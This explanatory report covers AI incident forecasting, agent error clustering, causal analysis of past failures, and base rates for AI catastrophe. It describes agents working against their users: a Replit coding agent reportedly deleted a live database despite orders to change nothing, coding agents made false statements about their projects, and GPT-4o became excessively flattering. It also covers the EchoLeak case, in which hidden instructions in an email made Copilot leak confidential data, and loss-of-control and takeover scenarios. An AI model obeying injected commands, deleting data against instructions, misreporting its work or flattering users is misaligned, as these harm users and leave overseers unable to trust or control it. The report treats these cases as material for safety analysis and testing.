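The model's average error was smaller than the baseline's, but the baseline was closer in two of the three years. The model's whole advantage comes from 2024, when recorded incidents rose by 44%. A baseline based on a three-year average tends to lag behind growth that fast.

A tougher comparison is with the rule that each year's percentage growth will match the previous year's. On the team's figures, that rule gives 227 incidents for 2024, an error of 12, almost as small as the model's. For 2025 it gives 310, close to the model's 302. So these tests don't show that the model is much better than assuming that growth will continue.

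Hindsight also helped, because the team dated the change in growth to 2021 after seeing what followed. Someone forecasting 2022 at the end of 2021 could not have known that the faster growth would last.

The team gave each forecast a range that should contain the actual number 90% of the time. If incidents were independent, a forecast of 120 would typically miss by about 11, so chance alone hardly explains the miss of 29 in 2023. The team allowed for extra uncertainty about growth and, after a narrower range missed 2023, adjusted the amount until the ranges covered all three test years. That is a reasonable way to choose a range, but it leaves no years to test it on. Three years would be too few anyway, because ranges that captured only 70% of outcomes would still capture three in a row about a third of the time. The tests also looked only one year ahead, while the forecast runs to 2030.

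The model cannot predict a fall in the total because the team constrained it never to decline. In practice, the total could decline if safeguards improved or the database lost its funding. The team acknowledges that the model leaves out future policies and that growth would level off once AI is fully adopted.

The headline result, that there will be 6 to 11 times as many incidents by 2030, also contains a mistake. The team divided its forecast range for 2030, roughly 1,250 to 2,500, by 215, which the text gives as the 2025 figure. In the team's table, 215 is the total for 2024, and the forecast for 2025 is 302. Dividing by 302 instead gives about 4 to 8 times as many.

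### What the database recorded next

The forecast of 302 incidents for 2025 fell 17% short of the 362 recorded in Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. The team made the forecast when most of the year was already over. By October, Booth reported, incidents had already passed the 2024 total.

The two figures aren't fully comparable. For 2024, the AI Index gives 233 incidents where the team had 215, and *When AI goes wrong*, a July 2025 article in The National, gives 265. Editors keep revising the counts for past years. The team may also have lost any incidents that had no risk label yet when it merged the database with a separate file of labels. If its data would have missed the same fraction of incidents in 2025 as in 2024, the comparable total is about 334 and the forecast was only 10% too low.

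But the total for 2025 is still rising as editors add more incidents from that year. They number incidents in the order they enter them, so an incident's number doesn't show when it happened. Atherton lists the dates of the incidents added from May to July 2026. Of the 122 numbered from 1471 to 1592, 72 happened in 2026, 37 in 2025 and ten earlier, and three have no date. Adding those 37 to the AI Index's count would bring 2025 to about 399, which would make the forecast 24% too low.

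It is too early to score the forecast of 438 incidents for 2026. The AI Incident Database added about 336 records between the start of February and the middle of September. If 60% of them describe events from 2026, the same share as in Atherton's list, that makes roughly 200 incidents, plus any that editors entered in January. Editors will enter many more of the year's incidents in 2027. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an average delay of 170 days for incidents involving driverless cars.

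The more distant forecasts also depend on how much work the editors can do. According to the hackathon team, one person compiled half of the database's reports. From May to July 2026 the editors added about 1.6 incidents a day, but recording 1,902 in a year would take more than five a day. The count could therefore level off because the editors couldn't keep up, even if harm kept growing. The OECD's automated monitor has no such limit, and it logged 435 incidents in January 2026, according to the AI Index.

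A survey in the AI Index gives another reason to doubt that the database's growth measures how fast failures are increasing. The share of organisations that reported any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while the database's yearly count rose by 55%. The survey does show some worsening, as the share of affected organisations with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

### When one error makes another more likely

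Poisson regression treats incidents as independent, but the errors of an AI agent may not be. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, then misunderstand the result of that edit. A *Hawkes process* is a model for events that cluster in this way. Each event raises the rate of further events, and the effect then fades:

current rate = baseline + sum of (boost × e^(−time since each past event ÷ s))

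Here s sets how quickly the effect fades. Suppose an agent normally makes one error per 100 minutes, each error initially adds five per 100 minutes to that rate, and s is two minutes. Just after an error, the agent is six times as likely as usual to make another. Two minutes later it is 2.8 times as likely, and after ten minutes its rate is almost back to normal.

In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model of this type predicts errors better than one that ignores past errors. They searched the logs of coding agents working on five software projects for actions that could not work, such as opening a file at the wrong location, and for false statements about the project. In one session, an agent tried to read a script through an incorrect path, and three minutes later it reported that a piece of setup was missing, although it had already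 seen that setup in the code.

They fitted both models to 85 sessions and tested them on 78 others, which contained 52 incidents. Both models took account of which project the agent was working on, how long the session had lasted and some information about which AI model was in use. Only the Hawkes model also used earlier errors in the session.

The Hawkes model predicted the timing of errors better than the other model by 10.04 *nats*, with a 90% interval of 3.0 to 17.6. A difference in nats is the natural logarithm of how many times as likely one model made the same events as another did. A model scores well if it gives a high rate when errors occur and a low rate the rest of the time. Since e^10.04 is about 23,000, the Hawkes model made the observed timings about 23,000 times as likely over the whole test. Spread evenly over the 52 incidents, that is an improvement of about 21% per incident.

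The evidence is also limited. Only eight of the 78 sessions contained more than one error, and 49 contained none. An earlier test on 26 of the same sessions gave a gain of 1.9 nats, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 6.5, so it did not rule out a gain of zero. Yan and colleagues had tried several versions of the model on these data before running the larger test, and they call the result exploratory.

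Errors can also cluster without causing one another. The times in these logs include periods when agents were idle, and the 163 sessions averaged six days. A recent error may help predict another partly because it shows that the agent is currently working.

A second dataset avoids this problem by counting an agent's decisions instead of minutes. It comes from ODCV-Bench, a benchmark that gives agents tasks with conflicting goals and constraints. In 270 of 9,017 decisions, the agent made a technical mistake, such as calling a tool without the required input. Knowing about earlier mistakes improved the predictions by 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions, with a 90% interval of 1.9 to 7.0. Idle time can't explain this improvement, but it might be because some runs were harder than others.

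Someone supervising an agent may not need to know whether the first error caused the later ones or the task is just difficult. Either way, if one error signals that others are likely in the next few minutes, that is a good time to check the agent's work. The result doesn't help predict how many incidents will occur in a year, except as a warning that clustered errors make totals less predictable than a Poisson model implies.

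### Driverless cars and the use of miles

Driverless cars are one of the few AI systems with a good public measure of exposure. Companies that test them in California must report their collisions, and the state publishes how many miles the cars drive. An analyst can therefore forecast crashes as one would air accidents, by multiplying the past crash rate per mile by the miles a company plans to drive.

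Abraham and colleagues used California's mandatory collision reports to check what an analyst could learn from the AI Incident Database alone. The database had 75 driverless-car incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, and none in 57% of the months. They corrected for reporting delays and miles driven, then used a statistical model to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". They judged that no such model was adequate by itself and recommended that a panel of experts make the decision with the model's help.

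Exposure is even harder to measure for systems that have no equivalent of a car's odometer. For deepfakes, the same researchers had to estimate it from the number of stars users had given eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars show interest in a program but not how much it is used, since one person can make a single video with it or thousands.

The robotaxi company Waymo has the most extensive record. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In its published comparisons, Waymo bases the human rate on police-recorded crashes in the areas where its cars drive and adjusts it for unreported crashes.

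This method is open to dispute because Waymo does the analysis itself and nobody knows exactly how many human crashes go unreported. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober person in a new car would be a harder standard to beat. Accounting for these problems could shrink the 82% difference considerably. But the human rate would have to be more than five times too high to eliminate it, which is hard to believe.

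For deaths, however, 270 million miles is still a short record. At the recent American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance, so a difference of one or two could easily be chance.

An average can also hide a weakness that appears only in certain conditions. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, so these events added no crashes to its record. Its cars kept running on city streets, as Fortune reported.

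The AI Incident Database can't be used to calculate Waymo's crash rate, but it did contain a warning. Atherton's list includes Incident 1547, in which Waymo cars reportedly entered closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California. It is dated 11 April, seven months before the ban. The list also includes incidents in which one Waymo car drove onto a flooded road and was swept away, and another reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting.

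### Reports, failures per use and harm

The number of *reports* is the easiest of these quantities to forecast, at least for the next year. The hackathon team's one-year forecasts were too low by 5% to 19% in the three test years, and its forecast for 2025 missed by 10% to 24%, depending on which count is used. That is accurate enough for planning how many editors a database needs. The forecast for 2030 is much less reliable, because small differences in annual growth compound. If reports grew by 30% a year instead of 44.5%, there would be about 1,120 in 2030, which is below the team's 90% range.

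*Failures per use* matter more to someone deciding whether a system is safe, and analysts can forecast them where they know both the number of failures and the amount of use. Robotaxi crashes on familiar streets meet this condition. AI companies could meet it for their own agents by sampling the agents' runs. For most other systems, outsiders can't even measure the current rate. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a government workshop, the database's founder concluded that "nowcasting", which means estimating what is happening now from incomplete reports, is possible but "super hard" (McGregor, 2026).

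Harm is even harder to forecast, because it depends on how much people use a system, how often it fails and how bad each failure is. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, therefore compare two periods to establish only whether harm and use are rising or falling, and whether harm grew faster than use. If both use and harm per use are rising, they call the trend "escalating". If use is rising but harm per use is falling, they call it "mitigating". They give no answer when the plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100.

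They applied this to conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching incidents for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. But some of the 2025 records covered many people, such as one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The researchers estimated that the 12 records from 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations.

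Mengesha and colleagues concluded that total harm had risen while harm per use had fallen, because use had grown even faster. A forecaster who expects both trends to continue could predict more harmful conversations in 2026 and a lower risk of harm per conversation. Predicting the number of harmful conversations would be much harder to defend, since the estimate for 2025 already varies elevenfold. A forecast of total harm across all AI systems would also have the problem of heavy tails.

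## How can one system's past failure reveal a weakness in another?

A past failure can reveal a weakness in a new product if the conditions that produced the failure also exist in that product. The new product could then fail in the same way even if it belongs to another industry, while a failure in a nearly identical product may not matter if the new one lacks those conditions. For an engineer designing the product, checking for these conditions is usually more useful than knowing how many AI incidents there will be next year.

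### A fine for a shirt

In 2021 David and Paula Knight received a fine for driving their van in a bus lane in Bath, more than 120 miles from their home in Surrey. The photograph in the letter showed only a woman walking in the bus lane in a shirt with the word "KNITTER" on it. The traffic camera had mistaken the word for the van's personalised number plate, KN19 TER. The Drive's *Driver Fined After Traffic Camera Thinks Pedestrian’s Shirt Is a License Plate* (2021) reports that the strap of the woman's bag covered part of the word.

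The word and the plate each have seven characters, and five of them match. A capital I looks much like a 1. A T doesn't look like a 9, but the strap may have hidden that letter.

At least four conditions made the fine possible:

- Text that wasn't a number plate could appear in the camera's view.
- The system accepted the text without confirming that it was on a vehicle.
- An inexact reading could match a real registration.
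- Nobody noticed, before the fine went out, that the photograph showed no vehicle.

It isn't clear why nobody noticed the error. David Knight assumed that no one had looked at the picture. But Bath and North East Somerset Council's *Moving Traffic Enforcement Consultation* promises human review of each recorded contravention, in line with the council's approach to bus lanes. If someone did review this one, they may have checked only the number. A new rule would fix the problem if the review was skipped, but not if the reviewer was careless.

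The AI Incident Database's *Incident 171* lists four technical failures, including a misconfigured threshold and a misidentified context, but labels them all "potential". Its summary describes the person fined as a Bath resident wearing the shirt, which contradicts the news report.

Suppose a company is developing an app that pays invoices. An employee photographs an invoice, and the app reads the supplier's name, finds the closest match in a list of suppliers and sends the money. Payments under £500 go out without review.

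| Condition in Bath | Is it present in the invoice app? |
|---|---|
| Other text could appear in the picture | Yes. People photograph invoices on desks, next to other papers |
| The system did not confirm that the text was on a vehicle | Unknown. The app may not confirm that a name comes from the right part of the invoice |
| An inexact reading could match a real registration | Yes. The app picks the closest name |
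| Nobody noticed that the picture showed no vehicle | Yes, for payments under £500 |

The app's errors are harder to catch because a supplier who receives someone else's money may keep quiet, whereas the Knights had every reason to complain about a fine.

The developer can turn this comparison into a test. A tester photographs 300 invoices, each lying partly on top of a document that names a different supplier, with a pen across a letter or two. The app passes if it pays the right supplier or refers the invoice to a person. Photographing the same invoices alone would show whether the extra text causes the errors. If the app passes all 300 times, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 1% on its error rate for photographs like these. The test doesn't measure how often customers take such photographs.

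Omitting the same check can do much more harm in another system. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 245*, San Francisco police stopped and restrained an innocent person at gunpoint after a license plate reader misread a number as that of a stolen vehicle. The stolen vehicle was a different make, and the police had not checked the reading against the photograph. The database counts two events as "variants" only if they share the same causes, similar harms and the same systems. These two cases would therefore not count as variants, although a careful look at the photograph could have prevented both.

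### Fault trees and STPA

One method engineers use to list causes systematically is a *fault tree*, which starts with the failure and works backwards, joining causes with AND and OR. In the Bath case, the failure at the top is "a fine goes to the owner of a vehicle that wasn't there". An AND joins the four conditions below it, because removing any of them would have prevented the fine. Under the missed photograph, an OR joins two possible reasons, that nobody looked or that someone looked carelessly.

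The analyst then identifies the *minimal cut sets*, which are the smallest combinations of faults that can cause the failure. This tree has two, one for each reason the photograph went unnoticed. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests using these sets to decide which weaknesses to measure and fix first.

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) concentrates on how the parts of a system control one another. It has four steps:

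1. The analyst names the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Reversing a hazard gives a safety rule. If the hazard is a fine without a vehicle in the picture, the rule is that every fine needs a picture of the vehicle.
2. The analyst maps who or what controls each process, and what feedback each controller gets. In Bath, the enforcement office controls the fines, and the photograph is its feedback.
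3. The analyst looks for *unsafe control actions*, such as sending a fine when the picture shows no vehicle, or cancelling a wrong fine too late.
4. The analyst works out how each unsafe action could come about. For example, the reviewer's screen might show the number in large type and the photograph only on request.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) stresses that a loss can occur even when every component works properly. In Bath, all the components may have been working as designed: a camera that reads any text, software that tolerates a doubtful character on a muddy plate, and an office that sends fines promptly.

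Touzet and colleagues give an AI example in which an automated checker approves a disguised request for a dangerous laboratory procedure and the human override comes too late. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive safety rules for advanced AI, including one that safeguards must always match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy of the model in use. An analyst can derive such a rule without drawing on any past incident, but STPA doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to break it.

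### Finding the cause of an agent's failure

Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan adapted methods for investigating human error to AI agents in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They sort causes into three groups:

- *System factors* come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools.
- *Contextual factors* come from the situation, such as a vague task, a tool with too much access or a web page containing hidden commands.
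- *Cognitive errors* are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't assume that it thinks like a person.

For example, a coding agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code (observation), miss that subscriptions require repeated billing (understanding), build its own card form when a safer ready-made one exists (decision), or leave out error handling (action).

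These causes can be hard for outsiders to tell apart. In 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, leak confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, but Ezell and colleagues found that public information was not enough to determine why the attack worked.

| Open question | Type of cause | Evidence needed |
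|---|---|---|
| Why did the software around the model fail to block the email or the leak? | System | Logs from each component and a history of changes to the defences |
| What kind of email could get through? | Contextual | The email as Copilot received it |
| Did the model mistake the hidden commands for the user's, or recognise them and obey anyway? | Cognitive | The model's written reasoning, inputs and outputs |

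The answers matter to other companies. A product with a better filter may be safe if Microsoft's filter was the only problem, but if the model follows commands even after identifying them as an outsider's, any product built on that model could be exposed.

Investigators may arrive too late to get the evidence. In 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping full logs for an initial period, and for longer when agents do risky work.

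Even a developer with full access to a model may be unable to explain why it failed. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial. A model's written reasoning can also differ from the process that produced its answer.

### Searching for relevant cases

A product designer can't read thousands of incident reports. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, describe a tool that searches 2,034 incidents from the AIAAIC Repository for those most relevant to a new product. A language model, GPT-4o, first describes the product and each incident using the same eight features, including the type of technology, the industry, the users and the deployment setting. RiskLens then calculates a score:

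relevance = σ(sum of weights for matching features + weight × text similarity + constant)

The function σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The type of technology has the largest weight, 1.18, so a match on that feature would raise a score from 0.50 to 0.76. RiskLens shows the user the five highest-scoring incidents, along with scenarios in which something similar could happen to the product and suggestions for preventing it.

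Tang and colleagues compared the incidents retrieved by RiskLens with those retrieved by a search based only on text similarity. With GPT-4o as the judge, RiskLens won 212 of 246 comparisons (86%), and 128 of 150 (85%) on products from the following twenty months. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, RiskLens retrieved a case in which chatbot users could see other people's private conversations, while the text search retrieved a dispute over the images Adobe used to train an image generator.

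However, GPT-4o, which judged the results, had also produced the relevance ratings that Tang and colleagues used to train RiskLens, so the tool had partly learned what its judge rates as relevant. A human rater agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of 50 sampled pairs. This agreement makes the result more credible but doesn't show that the chosen incidents reveal real weaknesses.

Tang and colleagues also studied 21 people familiar with AI, including graduate students and researchers. In a session of up to two hours, each participant drew a plan for assessing a product's risks, used RiskLens and then revised the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, such as completeness and confidence. But there was no control group and nobody else rated the plans, so the participants might have given the same ratings after thinking about the product for longer without RiskLens.

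Participants' comments on what RiskLens had left out were more informative. They wanted to know whether a failure would affect children or other vulnerable groups, which country's laws applied, what safeguards existed and whether a fix was practical. One pointed out that an incident involving the use of data without consent might not be relevant to a company that had already obtained informed consent.

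Tang and colleagues turned these comments into 13 more features, and the expanded version won 91% of its comparisons. The rise from 86% is weak evidence of improvement, because GPT-4o was now judging by criteria drawn from the same comments. The expanded version gives the most weight to deployment setting, while failure mechanism ranks tenth of 21 features and existing safeguards fourteenth. That order would not help the maker of the invoice app find the Bath case, because the app and the traffic camera share a failure mechanism and a missing safeguard but differ in setting and industry. Someone looking for causes should probably search by failure mechanism first.

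Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, trained models to link a new report to the incident it describes in the AI Incident Database. The best model placed the correct incident in its top three for 98.2% of test reports when given the title and text, and for 77.2% when given only the title. This could save the database's editors a lot of work. Matching different incidents with the same cause is harder, because they may not share the names and places that usually connect reports of a single incident. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overlook causal mechanisms.

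### Turning records into tests

The Agent Incident Registry of Kumar and colleagues is designed to make causes easier to compare. Each of its 487 records includes a supporting quotation and, where the sources allow, the kind of agent, how independently it acted, what triggered the event and which safeguards were present. The registry also separates harm that occurred from harm that researchers showed to be possible. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything, which counts as realised harm. EchoLeak is classed as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

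Kumar and colleagues use the records as starting points for test scenarios and to find gaps in existing tests. They examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases. In each, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent retrieves. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. An agent that resists every attack in InjecAgent could therefore still delete a database when no attacker is involved.

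To turn the Replit case into a test, a developer could give an agent a copy of a database, an order to change nothing, and a task that would be easier if the agent deleted a table. The agent passes if it leaves the database alone and reports the problem. Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and the options for recovery. If the agent fails only when it has permission to delete, the developer knows to restrict that permission.

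The registry is less useful for choosing between safeguards, because the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't show how the safeguards performed. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. This could have influenced which cases they collected and how they labelled them.

Companies could build similar tests from their own private incidents. McGregor recommends that a company's lawyers help translate incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. A test can preserve the technical lesson without describing who was harmed.

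### Adding probabilities

A list of causes doesn't show how likely a failure is. SaferAI, a research organisation, combines causal scenarios with numerical estimates. For misuse by attackers, the method of Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, amounts to:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that all steps succeed × damage per success

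The modellers first estimate these quantities for attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then estimate how access to a model with a given benchmark score would change those quantities. The experts give ranges, and a computer draws thousands of random combinations from them to produce a spread of possible losses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Its starting estimates come from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review, and nine experts helped estimate the effect of AI.

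Suppose 50 criminal groups each attack four companies a year. An attack succeeds if the group tricks an employee (a 50% chance) and then gets past the company's internal defences (20%), and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raises the chance of tricking an employee to 70%, expected harm rises to $28 million.

Modellers could use incident data to update each of these numbers. Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, which combine an earlier estimate with new evidence. Suppose the modellers treat the experts' estimate of 20% as equivalent to ten observed attempts, two of which succeeded. Investigators then obtain logs of 20 real attempts to get past internal defences, of which eight succeeded. Together, these make ten successes in 30 attempts, or 33%, which raises the expected harm to about $47 million.

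An estimate based on public records would be higher, because failed attacks rarely make the news. An analyst who saw only the eight successes would calculate ten successes in 18 attempts, or 56%, and expect about $78 million of harm. Updating the estimate therefore requires records of near misses, as nuclear precursor analysis does. Attackers also learn from their failures, as Touzet and colleagues note, so even a complete record of past attempts may understate their chance of success next time.

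Murray and colleagues concede that there is too little data on actual harm from AI to validate such models, but argue that numbers at least make errors easier to detect. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, the modellers know they need to review it.

### Do these methods prevent failures?

None of these studies measured whether products failed less often because their developers had learned from earlier incidents. Publishing a case doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In February 2026, long after the San Francisco case had entered the AI Incident Database, a camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread an SUV's number plate, and police detained an innocent couple at gunpoint with their six-week-old baby in the back (Institute for Justice, *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint*, 2026). The Sherwood incident doesn't show that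 the methods fail when people use them, and plate readers have also become far more common.

Hindsight makes these methods, like histories of old disasters, look better than they are. It is easy to list the conditions behind the Bath fine after seeing the photograph, and the record omits the other shirts and signs that traffic cameras have presumably captured without anyone being fined. Testing the invoice app partly avoids this problem because the developer doesn't know the result in advance.

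Some failures also have no precedent. In the RiskLens data, autonomous agents made up 1% of the products collected up to October 2024 and 18% of those added later, so an archive of older incidents may contain few good matches for new products. Fault trees and STPA can include events that have never happened, but Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that foreseeing every path to harm is very difficult for a technology with so many uses.

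Researchers could directly test whether learning about past incidents helps product teams prevent failures by randomly assigning teams to receive either relevant incidents or only a general checklist. If 5% of products normally had a serious failure in their first year and receiving the incidents halved that rate, the study would need about 900 products per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study could be much smaller if researchers instead compared how products performed on the same safety tests before release. If receiving the incidents cut the share of products that failed from 50% to 30%, about 90 products per group would be enough.

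## Do past catastrophes give a base rate for an AI catastrophe?

Researchers cannot estimate the risk of a catastrophe that kills a large share of humanity by counting failures, as they can with product safety tests. Some forecasters have therefore looked for a base rate in the history of wars, epidemics and extinctions. Their estimates depend heavily on which of these events they treat as comparable to an AI catastrophe.

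### One event, many base rates

A forecaster can defend several base rates for an AI catastrophe, depending on which past events they count as comparable, just as an airline passenger can defend several accident rates. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class in 1949, and no general rule solves it. Narrowing the class makes its members more like the event being forecast but leaves fewer of them, and a class that matched the event perfectly would contain only the event itself.

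*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023), a survey of reference classes for superhuman AI, shows how widely base rates can differ. One class is the arrival of a much more intelligent species. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived, which suggests a base rate of 50%. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. The same extinctions give a rate of 6.25% when averaged over all eight species, and 0.11% when averaged over about 450 species of primate.

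Other reference classes give even higher base rates. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander points out that one could count the times an early human species gave rise to a more intelligent one that wiped it out, and get a base rate of "about 100%". Alexander uses this example to show how easily each side can produce a base rate that suits it, a practice known as "reference class tennis".

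*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that this isn't really a problem, because a probability is a model's prediction and not a hidden fact about the event. On this view a good model is calibrated, meaning that about a tenth of the events it gives a 10% chance should happen. This test works for car insurance, where insurers can compare models using data on thousands of drivers, but it doesn't help anyone choose between 50% and 0.11% for an event that can happen only once.

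### Eleven catastrophes since 1500

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (Steinhardt, 2023) uses a broader class of events. Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. The strictest list contains the 17 events that killed at least 1% of humanity in under a decade (eight famines, five wars and four epidemics). Eleven of them began after 1500, a rate of about 2% a year.

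Among these events, a catastrophe ten times as deadly was about ten times as rare. Steinhardt therefore puts the chance of one that kills 10% of humanity at 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years. At that rate, there would have been about one since 1500, so the estimate rests more on the fitted curve than on a count. The curve also overestimates how often smaller events occur in the record, predicting 0.2 a year that kill at least 0.1% of humanity when the recorded rate is 0.08. Steinhardt suggests that smaller events may be underreported, or that the true curve may have a different shape, in which case the largest events could be rarer than estimated.

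The base rate also depends on the period chosen. Catastrophes seem to become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. This is true even of famines, which better technology should have reduced, and Steinhardt suspects reporting bias. Catastrophes probably did become less common after 1950. A longer list, of events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, has 16 famines, wars and epidemics in the first half of the twentieth century and three in the second. A forecaster who used only the second half would get a rate about a fifth as high as one who used only the first. Steinhardt expects the improvement in food production to last but is less sure that the peace between major powers will.

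Years may be the wrong measure of exposure. World GDP has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the previous 19 centuries, so if catastrophes kept pace with economic growth, they should now be far more frequent. Steinhardt doubts that catastrophes have kept pace, but did not test this.

### What would have to be new about AI

Steinhardt uses the record to find causes as well as rates. Most of the causes fall into three groups: large natural events, self-replicating organisms that their victims have not adapted to, and coordinated groups of people seeking land, resources or power. These causes often combine. In the leading account of the Black Death, a changing climate drove infected rodents towards towns where famine had already weakened the residents.

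None of the many technologies people have invented has directly caused a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, so AI being a powerful new technology is no reason to go far above the base rate. A better reason would be that AI shares properties with the things that did cause such catastrophes. Steinhardt thinks it does, because AI systems can copy themselves, adapt quickly to new data, and probably learn to coordinate in much larger groups than people can. The historical record gives a 5% chance of such a catastrophe within 25 years. Steinhardt expected AI to add ten percentage points, which is a personal judgement that can't be confirmed from the record.

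Most predators don't wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve defences and a predator that eats nearly all its prey starves. Humans escaped both limits by reaching places where animals had never met such hunters, and by eating so many kinds of food that they could exterminate one species and live on others. By analogy, the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone depends heavily on whether AI systems still need people to run power stations and make chips. An AI that needs people would have trouble outliving them, although it could still do enormous harm.

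### Freitas-Groff's survey

Freitas-Groff collected estimates for six reference classes, five of which can be used to estimate the chance of human extinction. The table gives the figures for the 50 years after superhuman AI arrives.

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | 6.7% | 0.52% | 0–67% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% | 0.6–6.3% |
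| Serious defects in products | 2.3% | 0.06% | Almost 0–58.5% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0.14% | 0–0.1% |
| Other proposed extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% | 0.0004% | 0–0.06% |
| All classes, weighted | 3.75% | 0.03% | |

(The top of the range for AI systems must be wrong, since no mean can exceed the largest estimate. It matches the figure for ten years, so Freitas-Groff may have forgotten to scale it up. Freitas-Groff describes the whole exercise as rough.)

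The figure for inventions comes from a record with no extinctions in it. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard assumption for unknown probabilities, the Jeffreys prior, which gives this estimate after n inventions and no extinction:

estimated chance = 0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

The chance is 5% if n is nine, the number of distinct categories of threatening invention that the survey's figures imply, and 0.6% if n is 81, the number of individual inventions. With nine cases, the result also depends heavily on the starting assumption. Another common assumption, that every probability is equally likely at the outset, would give 9%. Freitas-Groff regards these figures as something like upper bounds, because they ignore everything else known about human survival. But a record with no extinctions is weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody would be around to record one.

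The figures for AI systems come from the AI Incident Database. Freitas-Groff fitted several statistical curves to the number of people killed in each incident and extended them to eight billion deaths. Bell-shaped curves gave zero chance of that many deaths, while heavy-tailed ones gave up to about 1 in 10,000 a year. None of the curves passed a goodness-of-fit test, and Freitas-Groff calls this class of incidents uninformative about extinction. The database had too few deaths to estimate the chance of a disaster from smaller events.

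The species reference class also requires an assumption about speed. Humans took thousands of years to exterminate the megafauna, so an AI that worked at a human pace would cause no comparable extinctions in its first 50 years. If time should instead be measured by computation, an AI could go through the equivalent of those thousands of years within 50. Freitas-Groff gives weight to both possibilities.

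The method used to combine the classes' estimates changes the final answer more than a hundredfold. An arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by their number, while a geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root. For estimates of 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%. If the weights express how likely each class is to be the right one, the arithmetic mean is correct under the rules of probability. But the answer then depends almost entirely on the weight given to the class with the highest estimate. With only two classes, species and other extinction threats, a 90% weight on species gives 6% and a 10% weight gives 0.7%. Freitas-Groff chose the weights partly by intuition and invites readers to change them.

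These figures don't conflict with Steinhardt's, because extinction is much rarer than the death of a tenth of humanity. Freitas-Groff also estimated that AI would control an average of roughly 16% to 26% of humanity's resources. Such control could be good or bad, and a record of mass deaths contains no information about it.

### The objection from Narayanan and Kapoor

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this approach as a basis for policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a base rate is reliable only to the extent that the process behind the past events resembles the process behind the new one. Choosing a different set of past accidents might change a driver's estimated risk by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. They write that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents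 provide no evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

People accept estimates of the risk from asteroids, even though no recorded impact has caused a global catastrophe, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and physics connects an asteroid's size to its frequency and damage. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

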